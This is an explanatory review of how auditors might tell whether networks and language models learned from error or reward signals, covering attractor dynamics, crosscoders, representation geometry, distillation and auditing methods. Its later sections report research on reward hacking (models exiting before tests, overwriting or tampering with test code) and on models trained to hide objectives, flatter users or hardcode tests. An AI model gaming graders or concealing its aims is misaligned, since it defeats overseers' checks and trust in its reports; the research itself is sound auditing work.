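*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* compares recurrent networks of 250 units that learned two decision tasks from either error or reward signals. In the harder task, a network receives two noisy streams of evidence and a cue showing which stream matters. Each stream consists of two numbers, and the network has to decide which number in the relevant stream is larger. The difference between them, called the coherence, sets the difficulty, so 0.9 against 0.1 is much easier than 0.52 against 0.48. The network answers after a delay.

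One set of networks learned from reward with PPO. The other learned from targets, which were to wait at every step before the last and then make the correct choice. The researchers stopped training each network when it reached 95% accuracy, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain what they found.

To see how the networks stored the evidence, the researchers kept the stimulus on longer than usual and let the activity settle into a lasting pattern, or attractor. The simplest attractor is a fixed point, where the activity stops changing. For example, a unit that halves its activity and adds 1 at each step goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. After any disturbance, it returns toward 2. Quasi-periodic activity keeps cycling but never repeats exactly. A point that moves 1 radian (about 57°) around a circle at each step is quasi-periodic, because no number of steps adds up to a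 whole number of turns.

The networks' units output zero whenever their input is negative. As long as the same units stay active, the network therefore follows a linear rule,

h(t+1) = W h(t) + s

where h is the activity of those units, W contains the weights between them and s is the constant input. The size of W's leading eigenvalue is the factor by which a small disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each step. With a factor of 0.9, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and the activity returns to its fixed point. If the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair of size 1.1, the activity spirals outwards until some units switch on or off. This changes the rule and can keep the activity circling within limits. The researchers classified such cases as quasi-periodic. Strictly, the eigenvalue shows only that the activity can't come to rest at that fixed point, since it could also repeat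 exactly or become chaotic.

The supervised networks almost always settled at fixed points. The networks trained by reward were quasi-periodic more often in both tasks, especially when the coherence was close to zero. They also had about equal numbers of units that preferred positive and negative coherence, while these numbers were often unequal in the supervised networks.

### Signal, noise or starting weights

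The two sets of networks differed in more than the form of their feedback. The paper lists as a limitation that it compared only PPO and Adam, but these aren't alternatives. PPO determines what update to make, and the software the researchers used for it applies that update with Adam by default. Both sets may therefore have used the same optimiser in the narrow sense. But PPO also samples its own actions, trains a critic and clips its updates, and any of these could affect the activity that develops.

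Even without random exploration, the two signals weight stimuli differently. In the earlier example of a unit with two outputs, the error update was proportional to 1 − p and the average reward update to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being correct. For an ambiguous stimulus with p = 0.5 and an easy one with p = 0.95, the error updates are 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10 to 1. The average reward updates are 0.25 and 0.0475, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The reward rule therefore gives relatively less weight to ambiguous stimuli, where the quasi-periodic activity appeared.

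A further control run could test whether this matters by training with targets but multiplying the update at the decision step by the network's current value of p. This gives roughly the average reward update without exploration noise. If these networks also became quasi-periodic, the noise would not be necessary for that behavior. If they settled at fixed points, exploration or some other part of PPO would be a more likely cause.

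The researchers also varied the initial recurrent weights, drawing them at random from between −δ and δ. Larger values of δ made quasi-periodic activity much more common after reward training but had little effect after supervised training. In their explanation, reward-driven exploration uses the activity a network starts with, while supervised training prunes it. Reward training might therefore create new quasi-periodic attractors or merely preserve existing ones. Counting these attractors before training, and again at several checkpoints, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

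Very small and very large values of δ often made training fail, and the analysis covers only the networks that trained successfully. If the two methods fail from different starting weights, the remaining networks are no longer perfectly matched. Attractors also continued to change after accuracy levelled off, so two networks with 95% accuracy may be at different stages of internal development.

### A comparison with monkeys

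In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol and colleagues trained recurrent networks to control a simulated primate arm, some by supervised learning and others by RL. They then compared the networks' activity with recordings from monkeys' motor cortex, whose training signal is unknown, during the same movements.

For such a comparison, researchers look for combinations of units that behave alike. They can't match units one to one, because a network's first unit has no special relation to a monkey's first recorded neuron. Suppose one network has two units with activities u and v, and another has two units with activities u + v and u − v. No single unit in the first matches one in the second, but half the sum of the second network's units is u, and half their difference is v. Canonical correlation analysis, a common statistical method,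 searches for such combinations and measures how closely they agree.

According to the preprint, only the RL networks matched the monkeys in both how their activity patterns were arranged and how those patterns changed over time. In a conference abstract with the same title, Codol (2025) claimed only that the RL networks matched the monkeys best. Unlike the supervised networks, the RL networks also adapted much as the monkeys did when something disturbed their movements.

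The RL networks operated at the "edge of chaos", where small differences between two states of activity neither vanish nor grow quickly. A 1% difference that halves at each step shrinks to about 0.03% after five steps, while one that doubles grows to 32%. At the edge of chaos, the difference stays near 1%, so the network retains information about its past for longer. In the supervised networks, such differences died away. This agrees loosely with the decision tasks, where supervised networks also had more stable activity.

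A reward signal alone did not produce the match, which depended critically on the simulated arm having realistic mechanical properties. An RL network with the wrong arm could therefore look less like a monkey. Earlier learning may also matter. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, point out that researchers often start such networks from random weights and train them directly on one task. An animal's motor cortex has already acquired many basic movements by the time it learns a task. If pretraining brings a network closer to the cortex, some of the gap between supervised networks and monkeys may come from the networks' lack of earlier learning.

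Codol and colleagues' design would also suit an AI policy whose training signal is unknown. An auditor could train one model by error and another by reward, then see which model's activity is closer to the policy's. But this only ranks those two models, and a third, trained with a mixture of signals or from different starting weights, might be closer than either.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

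A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers try to describe the model's activity with features. A feature is a direction in the activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a step in an argument. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and describes the activity at each token with the few active there. A crosscoder does the same for two or more models, using one shared list.

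To train a crosscoder, researchers give both models the same text and record the activity in one layer. At each token this gives two vectors, a_O from the original model and a_T from the trained one. The first part of the crosscoder, the encoder, combines them into one list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E_O a_O + E_T a_T + b)

E_O and E_T are matrices that the crosscoder learns, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part, the decoder, uses the list to reconstruct each model's activity:

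â_O = D_O f + c_O

â_T = D_T f + c_T

The constants c_O and c_T represent the original and trained models' activity when no feature is active. Column k of D_O is feature k's direction in the original model, and column k of D_T is its direction in the trained model. The crosscoder therefore assigns a feature the same strength in both models but can give it a different direction and length in each.

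Training minimises the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty on the features in use:

|a_O − â_O|² + |a_T − â_T|² + β Σ f_k (|d_O,k| + |d_T,k|)

where d_O,k and d_T,k are the two directions of feature k and the vertical bars denote length. A larger β makes the crosscoder use fewer features, at the cost of a less accurate reconstruction.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, measure how specific a feature is to one model with the relative decoder norm. They add up the absolute values in each direction and calculate

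trained model's sum / (original model's sum + trained model's sum)

The table gives four invented features in models whose activity has only two dimensions.

| Direction in the original model | Direction in the trained model | Relative norm | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | Shared |
| (0.1, 0) | (1.5, 0.4) | 0.95 | Specific to the trained model |
| (1.2, 0.6) | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | Specific to the original model |
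| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | Shared |

The last feature has the same size in both models but has turned by 90°. A relative norm of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that training left a feature unchanged. An auditor also has to compare the directions to detect a rotation.

### Features after SFT and RL

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B once by SFT and once by RL. They then trained a crosscoder on middle-layer activations from each trained model and its original. Half of the 400 million tokens came from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code, and half from general text.

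After both kinds of training, most features had relative norms near 0.5. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and left a noticeable number close to 0, while RL produced few features near either extreme. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

Features from separately trained crosscoders are hard to compare because the same feature number can refer to unrelated features. Shi and colleagues therefore also trained one crosscoder on the original, SFT and RL models together, and divided each feature's norm in one model by the sum of its norms in all three. If the norms are 1, 6 and 1, the SFT model's share is 0.75. If they are equal, each model's share is one third. With this crosscoder, they also found many more features specific to SFT than to RL.

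The two versions of each model were trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems but on different reasoning, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper presents their training data as identical. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote complete reasoning for the problems, and Shi and colleagues kept the responses that ended in correct answers. For RL, the model being trained wrote its own eight answers to each problem and received a score for each final result.

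The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a fiftyfold difference. In Piskorz and colleagues' distillation runs, a fivefold difference in learning rate could greatly change how many weights moved, even when the signal stayed the same. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain their milder changes, but a low learning rate and familiar text might. The most useful additional runs would be SFT at the lower rate and SFT on the RL model's own answers.

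The crosscoders' training text, which included reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, may have added to the contrast. That reasoning probably resembles the long worked solutions that the SFT models had learned to copy, so the crosscoders would have had many examples of that style to learn from. A crosscoder trained only on general text might find fewer features specific to SFT.

### Features that came and went

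Shi and colleagues also saved five checkpoints from each run and trained a crosscoder on every checkpoint paired with the original model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, but few features stayed on the RL lists from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. They conclude that SFT quickly forms a fixed set of features, while RL keeps changing which features matter.

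However, their caution about comparing separate crosscoders also applies here, since each checkpoint had its own. Rankings are also less stable when the values are close together. If the top SFT features have relative norms around 0.9 and most others are around 0.5, a measurement error of 0.02 will barely change the list of top features. If the top RL features are at 0.56 and hundreds of others are at 0.55, the same error could replace most of the list. The RL lists might therefore have changed even if the model had hardly changed.

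A simple control would be to train several crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint from different random starts. If their top 50 features differed as much as those from successive checkpoints, the turnover would be weak evidence about learning.

### When a shared feature looks specific

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders* (2025), Minder and colleagues report that crosscoders can label features as specific to one model when both models have them. They trace this error to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low.

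Suppose a concept is present with strength 0.8 in the original model and 3 in the trained one. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a reconstructed strength z that minimises

(a − z)² + βz

where a is the true strength. The best choice is a − β/2, or zero if that would be negative. With β = 2, the value Shi and colleagues used, the reconstructed strengths are 0 and 2. The relative norm is then 1, although the true strengths would give 3/3.8, or about 0.79. The crosscoder has erased a weak but real feature from the original model. How often this happens in practice depends on the scale of the activity as well as on β.

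The penalty also exaggerates smaller differences. True strengths of 2 and 3 give a relative norm of 0.6, but the reconstructed strengths are 1 and 2, which give 0.67. If both true strengths are 3, the relative norm stays at 0.5. This could make the difference between SFT and RL look larger than it was. If SFT strengthened or weakened many shared features considerably, and RL changed them only slightly, the penalty would mainly push the relative norms of the SFT features towards 0 or 1.

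A crosscoder can also split one concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with a reconstructed strength of 2 in each model has a penalty of β(2 + 2). Two separate features, each with a strength of 2 in its own model, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activity equally well, so the training objective doesn't favour the shared feature. After a split, the crosscoder would list one feature with a relative norm of 0 and one with a relative norm of 1, and an auditor might conclude that training had removed one concept and added another. Shi and colleagues found features at both extremes after SFT, which could result from either widespread splitting or real replacement.

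To check for missing features, an auditor can fit the original model's activity to the feature's strength without any penalty. Minder and colleagues propose a check of this kind. In the first example, it would recover the strength of 0.8 that the crosscoder had reduced to zero. Minder and colleagues also found that a different way of limiting the number of active features greatly reduced the problem. If Shi and colleagues' contrast persisted after these corrections, it would be stronger evidence of a real difference between the models, though the learning rate or the source of the answers could still be the cause.

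### The shape of the activity

Other methods describe the overall shape of the activity without naming individual features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measure how many directions a model uses. They record the activity at the last token of many texts and calculate how much of its variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If p_i is the share along direction i, the effective rank is

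exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the three stages of Tülu 3.1, a published training recipe. The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, then fell during RL with checkable answers. They link the fall to less varied answers. On a set of competition problems, the final model did better than the DPO model with 16 attempts each, but worse with 256.

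These stages followed one another in a single model, so this isn't a comparison of matched models. RL began after two stages that had raised the effective rank, and it might have affected the original model differently. The classification of a method between error and reward, such as DPO, also depends on what the auditor measures. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of weights, models trained with DPO resembled RL models, but by effective rank DPO resembled SFT.

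The clearest reason not to treat a falling effective rank as a sign of reward is that it also falls during pretraining, which uses an error signal. In the OLMo and Pythia model families, Li and colleagues found that the effective rank fell sharply at first, rose two- to threefold and then fell again. They reproduced the later rise and fall in a small mathematical model trained without reward. In that model, the fall required some tokens to be more common than others and the model to have fewer internal dimensions than tokens. When they replaced the logarithmic loss with squared error, the effective rank only rose, so whether it falls can depend on which error signal is used.

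They also found that much of a model's knowledge lies outside its strongest directions. OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% of questions correctly on the science test SciQ. It scored 15.5% with only its 10 strongest directions and 96.6% without those 10. An auditor who compared two models only along their strongest directions could miss most of what matters for their answers.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measure the region that each concept occupies. They collect a model's activity vectors for many examples of a concept, such as images of dogs or uses of words for multiplication. The average direction of these vectors is the concept's axis. The region covers all angles from the axis up to that of the furthest example, and all lengths from the shortest vector to the longest. They fit this region at every checkpoint to see whether the concept turns, spreads out or becomes more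 concentrated.

Tang and colleagues define the spread as 1 minus the cosine of the largest angle between an example and the axis. If every example lies within 10° of the axis, the spread is at most about 0.015. Adding one example at 40° raises it to about 0.23 if the axis doesn't move, so a single unusual example can look like a large change. They therefore also plot the share of examples within each distance of the axis.

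In the case studies by Tang and colleagues, RL on mathematics made a few concepts more concentrated in particular layers and left most almost unchanged. This fits the mild changes that Shi and colleagues found after RL. But Tang and colleagues contrast RL with pretraining, which reorganised concepts throughout the network in CLIP, a model that links images to text. Pretraining usually changes a network much more than a later stage does, whatever the signal. An SFT run from the same starting model would be a better comparison.

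The regions also overlap. Tang and colleagues tested each concept's region on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and calculated what share of the examples inside the region had it. Chance would give 50%. The share averaged 79% for groups of words in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 61% for mathematical terms, but only 50% to 55% for images in the models they tested. A region can thus contain nearly all examples of a concept and many examples of others, so a change in its shape doesn't necessarily affect only that concept.

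### Reward prediction errors without reward training

An auditor probably cannot infer training by reward just from finding features that resemble reward prediction errors, even though many RL algorithms use these errors to update the policy. Demircan and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 3 70B contained such features while it solved simple RL problems described in its prompt. By their account, the model had learned only by predicting the next token, which is training by error.

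Next-token prediction can produce such features because text often describes people and animals responding to rewards. For example, a text might describe a player who expects 0.4 points from a left lever and 0.5 from a right one. If the player tries the left lever and receives 1 point, the reward prediction error is 0.6. A player who corrects half the error each time will now expect 0.7 points from the left lever and will probably choose it next. To predict whether the next word is "left" or "right", a model benefits from calculating the same error, even though no reward has ever changed its weights.

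The reward in this calculation is part of the model's input text. In RL on a language model, the score usually goes to the training program after the model has finished its answer, and never enters the model's input. The program may use reward prediction errors to change the weights, but the model doesn't have to represent those errors. In GRPO, for instance, the program calculates both the baseline and the resulting error outside the model.

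The presence or absence of reward prediction errors in a model's activity therefore doesn't prove whether it learned from reward. A model trained by RL to play many games might also develop them if its prompt includes the rewards of earlier moves and it needs those rewards to choose the next move. Even then, these prediction errors would help the model learn within a game and would not be a record of the signal that changed its weights.

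### What changing a feature can establish

The evidence so far shows which features are present but not whether the model uses them. To find out, a researcher can switch a feature off or strengthen it and see whether the answers change. Shi and colleagues did this with features that might explain why RL on mathematics improved answers to questions about science and everyday life.

They began with questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right. For each of five tests, they selected the features that were much more active in the RL model at the last token of these questions, then kept those selected in all five. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the RL models lowered accuracy on the questions by 14.0 to 46.2 percentage points.

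They then set the features to a high value, 3.0, in the original models. The table shows the resulting gains, including on LogiQA and PIQA, two tests they had not used to choose the features. The third column gives the score for random guessing.

| Test | Answers to choose from | Random choice | Gain in Qwen3-4B-Base (points) | Gain in Qwen2.5-7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25% | 36.3 | 12.5 |
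| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | 20–25% | 21.2 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 4 | 25% | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Usually 4 | About 25% | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 4 | 25% | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 28.2 | 32.9 |

The random scores matter because Shi and colleagues selected only questions that the original model had answered incorrectly, so its score could only rise. A disturbance that made it choose at random would have raised its score from 0 to about 25% on a test with four answers per question. Seven of the 14 gains in the table are larger than random choice would produce. The other seven are not, and they include all four gains on tests that were not used to choose the features. The falls in the RL models have the opposite problem, because those models had answered every selected question correctly and could only get worse.

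Changing the same number of randomly chosen features by the same amount would strengthen the evidence, as would using all the questions in each test, including those the original model already answered correctly. If the selected features still helped more than the random ones, disruption alone would not explain the gains.

The features' function is also unclear. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA and 23.6% on OpenBookQA, about what random choice would give. It may have encoded many of the answers but failed to connect them to the choices in the test's format. RL raised its CommonsenseQA score to 50.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B's score fell slightly from 77.6%. The features might therefore help the smaller model select an answer rather than reason better. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already contained the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

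If that conclusion is right, the features are poor evidence about where the ability came from. Strengthening them helped models that had never been through the RL runs, so the connections from these features to better answers must have already existed, presumably from pretraining. RL may have made the features more active, but Shi and colleagues selected them by comparing the RL model only with the original one, so SFT might also strengthen some of them.

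Demircan and colleagues also intervened on the reward-prediction-error features they found in Llama and concluded that the model used them to calculate the value of its options. The features therefore affected the model's decisions, although it had learned by predicting text. To find out which signal produced a feature, a researcher would have to check whether the starting model already had it, follow it through the training checkpoints, and repeat the training with a different signal.

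## Models with mixed or undisclosed training

Unlike matched models, most released language models have a long training history, and their developers may publish only part of it. A model may also learn from another model's text, which can pass on behaviour that reward produced in the other model. An auditor studying a behaviour therefore has to ask both which signal changed this model's weights and which signal originally formed the behaviour.

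### Copying a model that learned from reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a mixed training history in unusual detail. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format, so the model had no target reasoning to match. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work, suddenly using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered a step.

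R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the pretrained model and built R1 in four stages, with three intermediate versions called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The table gives each version's percentage scores on the AIME, IF-Eval (which tests instruction following) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (which rates answers to general requests).

| Version | Latest training stage | Signal | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
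|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on checkable answers | Reward | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a small "cold-start" set | Error | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | Reward | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general text | Error | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL with checks and preference models | Reward | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The largest rise on AlpacaEval between successive versions of R1 came from RL, and the mathematics score rose by four points in an SFT stage, so instruction following can't be credited to SFT alone or mathematics to reward alone. Reward also influenced the SFT data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek sampled the cold-start examples from R1-Zero and filtered them heavily. For the second SFT stage, it sampled answers from the RL model, kept the good ones and assembled about 800,000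 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. An ablation that removed both RL stages would therefore leave some of the influence of reward, because the cold-start examples would still contain reasoning that R1-Zero had developed under reward.

DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists students based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one based on Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 samples curated with R1 and did not run RL on them, so in this stage they received only an error signal, with R1's text as the target. If one of these students stops mid-solution, writes "wait" and corrects itself, it is probably repeating a habit that reward strengthened in R1-Zero, so reward can shape a student's behaviour even if the student has never received one.

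The students can also outperform models of the same size trained directly on rewards. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) quotes average benchmark scores of 71.55 for a model distilled from R1 and 58.45 for its counterpart trained only by RL. Mistral found a much smaller gap, 60.71 to 58.91, for a model with 24 billion parameters. The distilled models benefited from the reward training of a stronger teacher, and a small model on its own may rarely find the solutions that such a teacher writes. These figures therefore don't show that error signals teach reasoning better than rewards do.

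Distillation also makes the comparison with a reference model unreliable. Suppose a student model starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for answers A, B and C from the earlier example, then copies the reward-trained policy's 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108 exactly. An auditor who compares the student with its own starting model, taking β as 1, would calculate that B's reward was 1.5 points higher than C's, though both rewards were zero. To recover the true rewards, the auditor needs the teacher's reference model, which the student's developer may never have had.

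A developer can distil another model by accident. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. If reward had shaped those models, R1-Zero could have inherited some of their behaviour from V3-Base before its own reinforcement learning began.

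### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher assesses the student's own answers, usually aims to reduce the reverse KL between the student's distribution S and the teacher's distribution T at each token. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) derives the gradient with the product rule, which gives two terms. One is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The other leads to the update

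θ ← θ + α r ∇ log S(y), where r = log T(y) − log S(y)

and y is a token that the student sampled. This is the REINFORCE rule without a baseline, as *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also points out. The reward r is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does.

The trainer can also skip sampling and compare the two distributions over every possible token. Suppose there are only three tokens. With a step size of 1, the two methods change the student's logits as follows.

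| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Change when comparing all tokens | Change after sampling A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.29 | −0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.36 | +0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.07 | +0.18 |

Comparing all tokens lowers the probability of C, because the teacher gives C a lower probability than the student does. When the trainer samples only A, the update reflects only that A was too likely, so it raises the probability of C along with that of B. These errors cancel over many samples, and the average update is the same for both methods.

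By the earlier definitions, the full comparison is an error signal and the sampled version has the form of a reward. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes the sampled version as the most widely adopted, because comparing a large vocabulary at every token takes a lot of computation. A compromise is to compare only the student's k most probable tokens.

Even the training code may not settle how to classify a run. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) backpropagates directly through a loss equal to half the square of log S(y) − log T(y). The gradient of this loss is (log S(y) − log T(y)) ∇ log S(y), so a gradient descent step is identical to the REINFORCE step above. Developers could therefore record either a loss or a reward for the same change in the weights.

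For an auditor, the teacher's history may matter more than this choice. A student of a reward-trained teacher moves towards reward-shaped behaviour under either version. If the teacher learned only from demonstrations, no task reward is involved anywhere, although the sampled update looks like RL. The student may also match the teacher poorly, because the teacher scores text that the student wrote, and its probabilities may be a bad guide where that text is unlike its own. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats these probabilities as a reward partly to make this problem visible.

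### Gaming the grader

Some models pass a test without doing the task, for example by writing a program that just returns the test's expected outputs. Such reward hacking seems to be strong evidence that a model was trained by reward, because getting a high score without doing the task helps a learner only if the score affects what the learner learns.

Reward can teach a model to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an RL environment built to do this, with 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A program can pass by exiting before the tests run or by recognising the test inputs. The researchers also trained control models in a version without these loopholes. If hacking appears only in the models trained with the loopholes, the loopholes are the likely cause. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* induced hacking in Qwen3-4B with two other environments,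 one where the model could overwrite its tests and one that partly rewarded it for sycophancy. DeepSeek encountered reward hacking while developing R1, and used scores from preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage because longer use could lead to hacking.

SFT can also increase hacking. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on worked examples of computer tasks. Most of the examples had no label showing whether they involved hacking, and about 44% of the unlabelled ones did. Given a prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked on roughly 30% of new tasks before SFT and roughly 80% after SFT without the paper's method for isolating the behaviour. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Qwen3-32B's original training as similar to R1's, so the model had probably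 been through RL already, and SFT may have strengthened a habit that reward had formed.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) uses an environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the code that tests its answer. Models learned this kind of hacking when just 1% of their SFT examples, which came from another model, contained it, and the behaviour resurfaced during later RL. An auditor with checkpoints only from the RL stage would see hacking increase under reward and might never look for the SFT examples that introduced it.

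Training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it may make hacking more or less common. Hu, Wright and colleagues found this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using documents about whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to hack, though they describe their results as preliminary.

A model that doesn't hack may still have learned from reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended hacking to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The amount of hacking depends on the model family as well as the training.

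If half of all models had been trained by RL on coding tasks, and 60% of those hacked compared with 30% of models trained only by SFT, seeing a model hack would raise the probability that it had RL from 50% to 67%. If many of the SFT models had been trained on the outputs of models that hack, so that 50% of all the SFT models hacked, the probability would rise only to 55%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. These estimates don't show whether the model cheated because of rewards, copied examples or the wording of the tasks.

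A hack that exploits a quirk of one grader is better evidence. Suppose a grader had an unknown bug that accepted any answer ending in two blank lines, and a model trained with that grader now ends all its answers that way. Few people would put this into demonstrations on purpose, so the model or its teacher probably discovered it through reward. The auditor would still need training records to tell which one did.

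### Finding a hidden objective

Auditors have had more success finding what a model tries to do than how it learned to do it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden reward-hacking objective. Marks and colleagues had taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they give higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate, and had then trained it to hide its objective.

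The audit also introduced a tool called user persona sampling, which makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another tool has the model continue text that has no chat format. Both may reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

A team could describe this objective perfectly and still be wrong to assume that a reward had taught it. A model that tries to please reward models might seem to have learned from the scores of a biased one. But the 52 claims were false, so they are unlikely to have come from the scores of real reward models. This problem differs from the reward ambiguity discussed earlier, in which many rewards fit the same policy.

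*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) used an open copy of the audited model to test a simpler way to look for such objectives. The method runs the fine-tuned model and its reference model on the same ordinary text and subtracts the reference model's logits from the fine-tuned model's. By default, it does this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears on the lists.

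This can reveal changes that sampling would miss. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" from 1 to 3.5 in a text about taxes, where the most likely token has a logit of 15. The model would still write "cake" there at most about once in 100,000 attempts, but the rise of 2.5 is easy to measure. On the copy of the audited model, the most frequent tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements, which pointed to at least a third of the 52 claims. The tokens identify subjects more than what the model believes about them. For example, "Kotlin" identifies the programming language in one claim but doesn't reveal that reward models supposedly penalise one of its features.

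### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

A related method compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, or added them to the model's activity while it wrote. A model that had learned false facts about baking began giving baking instructions in reply to unrelated requests.

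The researchers gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject or aim for 91% of them, using five questions to each model and its original. An agent without the activity differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and only 30% of the first agent's reports scored at least 4 out of 5, compared with 1% of the second's.

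Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. In three models, they replaced the activity along the trace with the original model's activity. All three then predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

The same explanation predicts a weaker trace when the training data are more varied, and the trace did weaken. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning examples. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than this one at every mixture they tested, up to two unrelated texts per fine-tuning example. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace in Minder and colleagues'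 tests.

Minder and colleagues compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well, even though the difference between the models included all the chat training. In models with several training stages, a late, narrow SFT stage could therefore dominate the comparison and hide the effects of earlier RL.

These traces sometimes contain clues to the training signal as well as the subject. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens for one model, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the model's artificial training documents. A preference for irrelevant formatting suggests that the model copied text from outside, because such formatting would rarely earn a reward, but it doesn't rule out RL at another stage. Minder and colleagues' models had all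 learned from fixed sets of text, so their results don't show whether narrow RL leaves a similar trace.

### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests auditing tools on 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or hardcoding test cases for impossible problems. Sheshadri and colleagues taught every behaviour by SFT, using either demonstrations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, which trains on examples marked as good or bad.

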